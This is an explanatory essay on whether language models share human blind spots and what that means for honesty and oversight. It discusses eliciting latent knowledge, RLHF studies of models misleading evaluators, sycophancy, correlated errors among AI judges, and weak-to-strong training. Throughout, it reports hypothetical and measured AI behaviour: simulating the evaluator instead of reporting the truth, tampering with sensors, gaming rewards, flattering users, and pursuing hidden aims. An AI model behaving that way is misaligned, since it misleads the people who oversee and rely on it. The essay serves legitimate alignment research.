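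Records of outcomes can help in another way. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work on Decision Transformer, which learned to predict sequences of actions together with a score for how well each sequence went. When users asked for a high score, it sometimes performed better than any sequence it had learned from. Similarly, a model trained on medical records that begin with the patient's outcome could continue a record that begins with a recovery. It would favour treatments that tended to precede recovery over those that doctors chose most often. It could still be misled if healthier patients got different treatments, and it couldn't learn from unrecorded outcomes.

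### Experts in the minority

When a few writers know better, the method by Prelec and colleagues finds them by asking people to predict one another's answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% to say yes, while the 20% who know better expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% actually say yes, so "no" is more popular than people predicted, and the method chooses it.

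The method needs a minority who know the answer and know they are in the minority. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried it on the answers of five assistants, along with ordinary voting and votes weighted by confidence, and none consistently improved on a single answer. The paper's main text and appendix give conflicting accounts of whether the method did well or badly on one set of only 35 very hard questions. The assistants were much better at predicting what language models would answer than at judging whether an answer was right. A predictor's training rewards the first ability, which doesn't by itself show which answer is right.

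In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but counting votes couldn't identify which answer was right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) describes using another model as a judge to compare the points where several lines of reasoning diverge. The developers trained the judge on cases where the majority was wrong, rewarding it for choosing a minority answer with better evidence. It was up to five percentage points more accurate than a majority vote, but the developers needed to know when the majority was wrong to train it.

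### Rewards for checkable answers

Post-training can use a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The model writes many solutions to a problem, and a program tests each one, for instance by running the code or comparing the final number with a known result. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the others less likely.

This reward doesn't depend on how popular an error is. In the example with one wrong answer at 0.6, greedy decoding always picks the error, but a checker always rejects it, so further training moves probability to the right answer even though it started out less likely. The model may also learn a better procedure. If it learns from rewards on geography questions to compare cities instead of states, it could also stop making the mistake about Toronto and Seattle.

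The checker can reward the right answer only if the model sometimes produces it. If the model produces it once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 attempts have an over 99% chance of including it at least once. If the model produces it once in a trillion attempts, the checker will almost certainly have nothing to reward. Pre-training therefore still matters, because it determines which answers the model produces often enough to be rewarded. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues make the same point about checking answers when the model is used. Extra attempts give a checker more candidates, but it can't find a right answer if all of them are wrong.

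This approach also works only where a reliable check exists. A program can test a proof or a piece of code in seconds, but the 1920s cook had no quick way to find out that vegetable shortening was bad for the heart. If the people who check the answers share an error, training will reinforce it.

### A proof that nobody had written

Automatic checking works best in mathematics, where current systems have already gone beyond anything in their training text. In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no efficient method exists for calculating a quantity called the permanent. For a two-by-two table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many more products. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that a 13-by-13 table gives more than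 six billion products, but that there are shortcuts for calculating the determinant.

In November 2026, an internal Claude model at Anthropic proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Every method built from additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic also published a version of its proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

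No person had managed this in 47 years, so human ability clearly doesn't limit current systems, even though they start from human text. But the result doesn't show what prediction alone can do. Leading models have had extensive post-training, which relies increasingly on rewards for checkable answers, and a company can let a system use a great deal of computation on a single problem. To find out how much prediction contributed, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem and computation.

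The proof is also poor evidence about blind spots. Valiant had stated the right answer in 1979, so the model had to supply a missing argument rather than overcome a mistake in the text it learned from.

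## What each view implies for alignment: honesty, oversight and motives

A program can check every step of a mathematical proof, but for most of what people want from AI systems, the only check is a person reading the answer. That person may have a blind spot, and it matters a good deal whether the model has the same one.

If a network represents human errors without sharing them, it could be very good at catching them. Asked about Reno, it could answer "west" and add that most people answer "east" because they compare the states. It could also correct and explain a mistake that doctors habitually make. But the same information can be used to predict which false answers people will accept. If most raters misplace Reno, training on their ratings rewards "east" however the model arrives at it. The model might give that answer because it emulates human reasoning and makes the same mistake, or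 because it represents the truth but has learned to give people the answer they want. A rater can't tell which of these has happened.

### Reporting the facts or simulating the judge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this problem with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might involve tampering with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there.

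The predictor would have to represent the tampering to predict that footage, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still in the vault. Getting it to answer honestly is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, where "latent" means that the people asking can't observe the fact themselves.

The obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, called a reporter, and train it on questions that people can answer confidently. Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and outputs that. The translator would report that the missing diamond is gone, while the simulator would report that it is safe.

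Suppose people label 1,000 training questions and get 990 right. The translator matches 990 labels and the simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If the developers remove the ten wrong labels, both reporters match every remaining label, so they have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on this second case, because even perfect labels don't determine which reporter training will produce.

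Kulveit's view implies that a language model already has most of what it needs to be a human simulator, because it has learned to run human reasoning. Yudkowsky's view implies that it has what it needs to be both the simulator and the translator, at least where it represents the fact as well as the person's mistake. But if the model shares a blind spot that all humans have, the translator has no better answer to report. The predictor in the vault example avoids this problem because it learns from cameras, which record things that people misinterpret.

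### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem mathematically. They describe the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, only some of which the developers can observe. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI system considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken signal makes an honest call that isn't truthful. They prove that honest answers are also truthful when the system is sufficiently capable and has enough information. Rewarding correct answers would then reward honesty, as long as the evaluator could always tell which answers were correct.

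Their next theorem covers an evaluator whose mistakes during training follow a pattern the system can learn. Every "robustly capable" system, meaning one that earns the highest possible expected reward however conditions change, then gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a system can't earn the maximum without copying the errors in the reward. A real model could stay honest and earn slightly less reward. Random mistakes by the evaluator need not have this effect, because the system can't predict them.

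The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels code as correct or faulty. A system could learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer will say. Both systems would score perfectly in training, but they would give different answers when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method does not favour one system over another when they perform equally well, it may produce either one. No such method can guarantee honesty if its feedback depends only on the system's behaviour.

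This is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem shows that training might produce a simulator of the evaluator, but doesn't give a probability. Real training methods also reach some solutions more easily than others. An honest reporter might be easier to learn than a simulator, and the theorem gives no evidence about whether it is.

Some of the other assumptions make honesty easier to achieve than it would be in practice. One is that people and the AI system divide the world into the same variables, and another is that every question refers clearly to one of those variables. The theorem about learnable mistakes applies more narrowly, to almost all settings with a single decision that affects only the reward.

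Developers could also give feedback based on what happens inside the network, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. One experiment gives some reason for hope. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and probes could usually still recover the right answer. But these models still had to answer correctly when "Bob" was absent, so training had kept the right answer available. Rewarding a model based on a probe's readings would also be riskier than only taking the readings, because training would then favour any change in the network that fooled the probe.

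### Do human ratings teach models to persuade?

The theorems leave open whether ordinary training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes models more misleading in practice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that it does. The researchers trained a version of Llama 2 to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using rewards from a second model that imitated human judgments. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

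In one version of the experiment, training barely changed the model's accuracy, but evaluators accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers after training, up from 41.0% before. In a programming task, the share they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with this set-up. The software had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, which made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model never saw the stories. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

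They then ran the training with complete stories, a newer Llama model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was gaming the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the gaming didn't return. The complete stories therefore seem to explain the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the written reasoning may have stopped the gaming.

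This re-examination covered only one of the original three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The original researchers defend their design in the forum version of the article, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They point out that many training systems cut long texts short, and that people with little time can't check a long document either.

The point about time is fair, but it means the experiment shows only what a model can learn from ratings when the judge can't check the evidence and the model usually can't see it. In most cases the model had no right answer to conceal, so the experiment is poor evidence that models exploit what they represent about human blind spots. Chandna and colleagues still accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

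In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged AI answers, half of which were wrong. They accepted more answers when they could also read the model's reasoning or an explanation. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was very high when the explanation argued only for the answer and lowest when it gave points on both sides. A model that represents where readers go wrong could therefore help them by including the case against its own answer.

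*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 500 people tried to discover a rule about numbers, which was that they were even. Feedback that confirmed people's guesses made them less likely to find the rule but raised their confidence by 9.5 points on average, while feedback that contradicted their guesses lowered it by 20.6 points. An ordinary GPT assistant raised confidence by 5.4 points, not significantly different from the effect of confirming feedback. If people give higher ratings to assistants that make them feel sure, training on those ratings could strengthen this effect even if the model does not represent human error in detail.

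### When the checker misses the same mistakes

If models share human blind spots, their mistakes should be easier for people to anticipate. A reviewer who knows why people misplace Reno could guess that the model will misplace Toronto too, and could use research on human judgement to identify many other errors to check for.

Post-training may reduce this advantage. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compares different ways of further training the same assistant. Training directly on human behaviour made it more human-like, while training on people's preferences could make it less so. Preference training concentrates probability on the responses people like, so the model covers fewer of the responses people actually give.

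Shared blind spots also make a second check less useful. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each miss 10% of the flaws in a piece of work. If they miss flaws independently, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same ones, 10% get through, and the AI's approval gives the human unwarranted confidence.

Developers increasingly use models to check other models, which raises the same problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Their measure corrects for chance agreement, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 91% of the time, they score 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and perfect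 agreement. The full measure also covers multiple-choice questions, where two models can choose different wrong answers, and uses the probabilities the models assign to the answers.

In a comparison of 130 models, grouped by accuracy and paired only with models from other developers, the more capable models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, so post-training may contribute to it.

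Models used as judges also favoured models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right compared with the small Qwen model's 41%. Across nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

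None of this shows that models' errors are becoming more like people's. The study included no human answers, and models can share errors for reasons unrelated to human thinking, as when models chose the same letters in response to random characters. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the trend, because two capable models that both give the right answer would appear to share an error. On school questions, the wrong answers that models prefer only weakly resemble students' choices.

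If models' mistakes are more like one another's than like people's, a human reviewer can catch errors that a second model would miss. If models and people share the same blind spots, adding either kind of reviewer does little good. To find out which is the case, researchers would have to give people and models the same questions and measure whether they choose the same wrong answers more often than expected from chance and the wording of the options.

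### Can a strong model outgrow a weak teacher?

People may eventually have to train models more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a small-scale version of this problem, with a weak model in place of the human teacher. They trained a strong base model on the weak model's answers, including its mistakes, and tested whether the strong model would do better than the weak one.

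They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If the teacher scores 60%, the student trained on its answers scores 70%, and the same student trained on correct answers scores 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. On a task closer to real post-training, predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

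The students copied some of their teachers' errors, because they agreed with their teachers more often than expected if they had copied only the right answers. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Stopping training at the best moment raised the share recovered on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

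Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Whether it would help with a human blind spot depends on which view of prediction is right. Greater confidence could overcome the teacher's error if the student represents the truth, but it strengthens the error if the student shares it.

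Human errors may also be easier to copy than those of a small model. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have clear representations of human behaviour, whereas the student models in their experiments may have had nothing similar for the behaviour of weak models. The outside view therefore implies that the better a model predicts human errors, the more easily it can learn to repeat them when people train it.

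Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, conclude that a simpler student, one whose learning is linear, inherits the parts of a teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, teachers whose average squared error is 5 produce a student with an error of 3 when the largest part of their error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 when that part lies inside. Li and Cai also prove that disagreements among teachers can't reveal an error they all share. Correct labels from another source can, and sometimes a modest number is enough. Large language models don't learn linearly, but a model trained on human text can represent many human errors.

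Goel and colleagues give a more hopeful reason for the student's success. Across 15 tasks, their students improved by 7.4 percentage points on average, although the teachers had started only 4.1 points ahead of them. Students gained more when they and their teachers made different mistakes, because each could be right where the other was wrong. By the same reasoning, people would have less to teach a model that shared their blind spots.

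Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports much better results, found mostly by AI. Two researchers spent a week adjusting known methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. The copies' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on code. But when researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it produced no significant improvement; Wen, Qiu and colleagues put the gain at half a percentage point in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

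The Claude agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score based on those answers. This let them discard any method that copied too many of the teacher's errors. People who share a blind spot can't produce a score like this, since they would mark the wrong answer as correct. The experiment also doesn't show whether these methods would filter out human errors, because the teacher was a small language model.

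### What a character shows about motives

AI assistants often come across as considerate people, but that does not show that the systems behind them have considerate aims or would act on them in situations nobody has tested.

The outside view gives a reason to be careful. Yudkowsky's actress can play a kind person without being one, and a network that writes kind words has likewise shown that it can predict what a kind person would write. It could have many different aims, or none. Friedl and colleagues support this caution with a general proof that if two aims call for the same behaviour throughout training, a training method that favours neither may produce a system that keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong aim in new situations. An assistant that aims to help users and one that aims to win their approval would behave identically, and seem equally considerate, wherever users can tell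 whether the help was good.

The usual reply is that the analogy assumes an actress with her own aims, and training may never have created one. Byrnes argues that a base model has no separate stage for deciding what to do with its predictions. If that is right, there may be nothing behind the character with its own plans, and any aims the system has would be those of the characters it writes.

This reply is more convincing for a base model than for an assistant trained heavily on results, because rewarding success strengthens whatever computation produces it, whether or not that computation suits the character. The coin-toss experiment with Claude gives the reply limited support, because the preference that appeared outside the Assistant's turn was the Assistant's, not a hidden rival's. But one test can't rule out that a system with other aims acquired the same preference in training.

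Even if only the character has aims, its good behaviour may not last. People can be vain, fearful or self-interested, and a network that learned from their writing can produce characters who are too. Training a model on bad medical advice made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, so a model can switch from a considerate character to another with little warning.

How human an assistant sounds is weak evidence either way, since further training can make the same model more or less human-like. Its behaviour is more informative when helping someone and pleasing them require different things. For example, researchers could give an assistant a user's business plan with a known flaw that the user is unlikely to find, and reward the assistant for the user's satisfaction. If it kept pointing out the flaw even as this lowered its reward, that would be better evidence that it aims to help than friendly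 conversation would be. The test would be much less informative if the model recognised it as a test, and a model that predicts people well may also be good at recognising tests.
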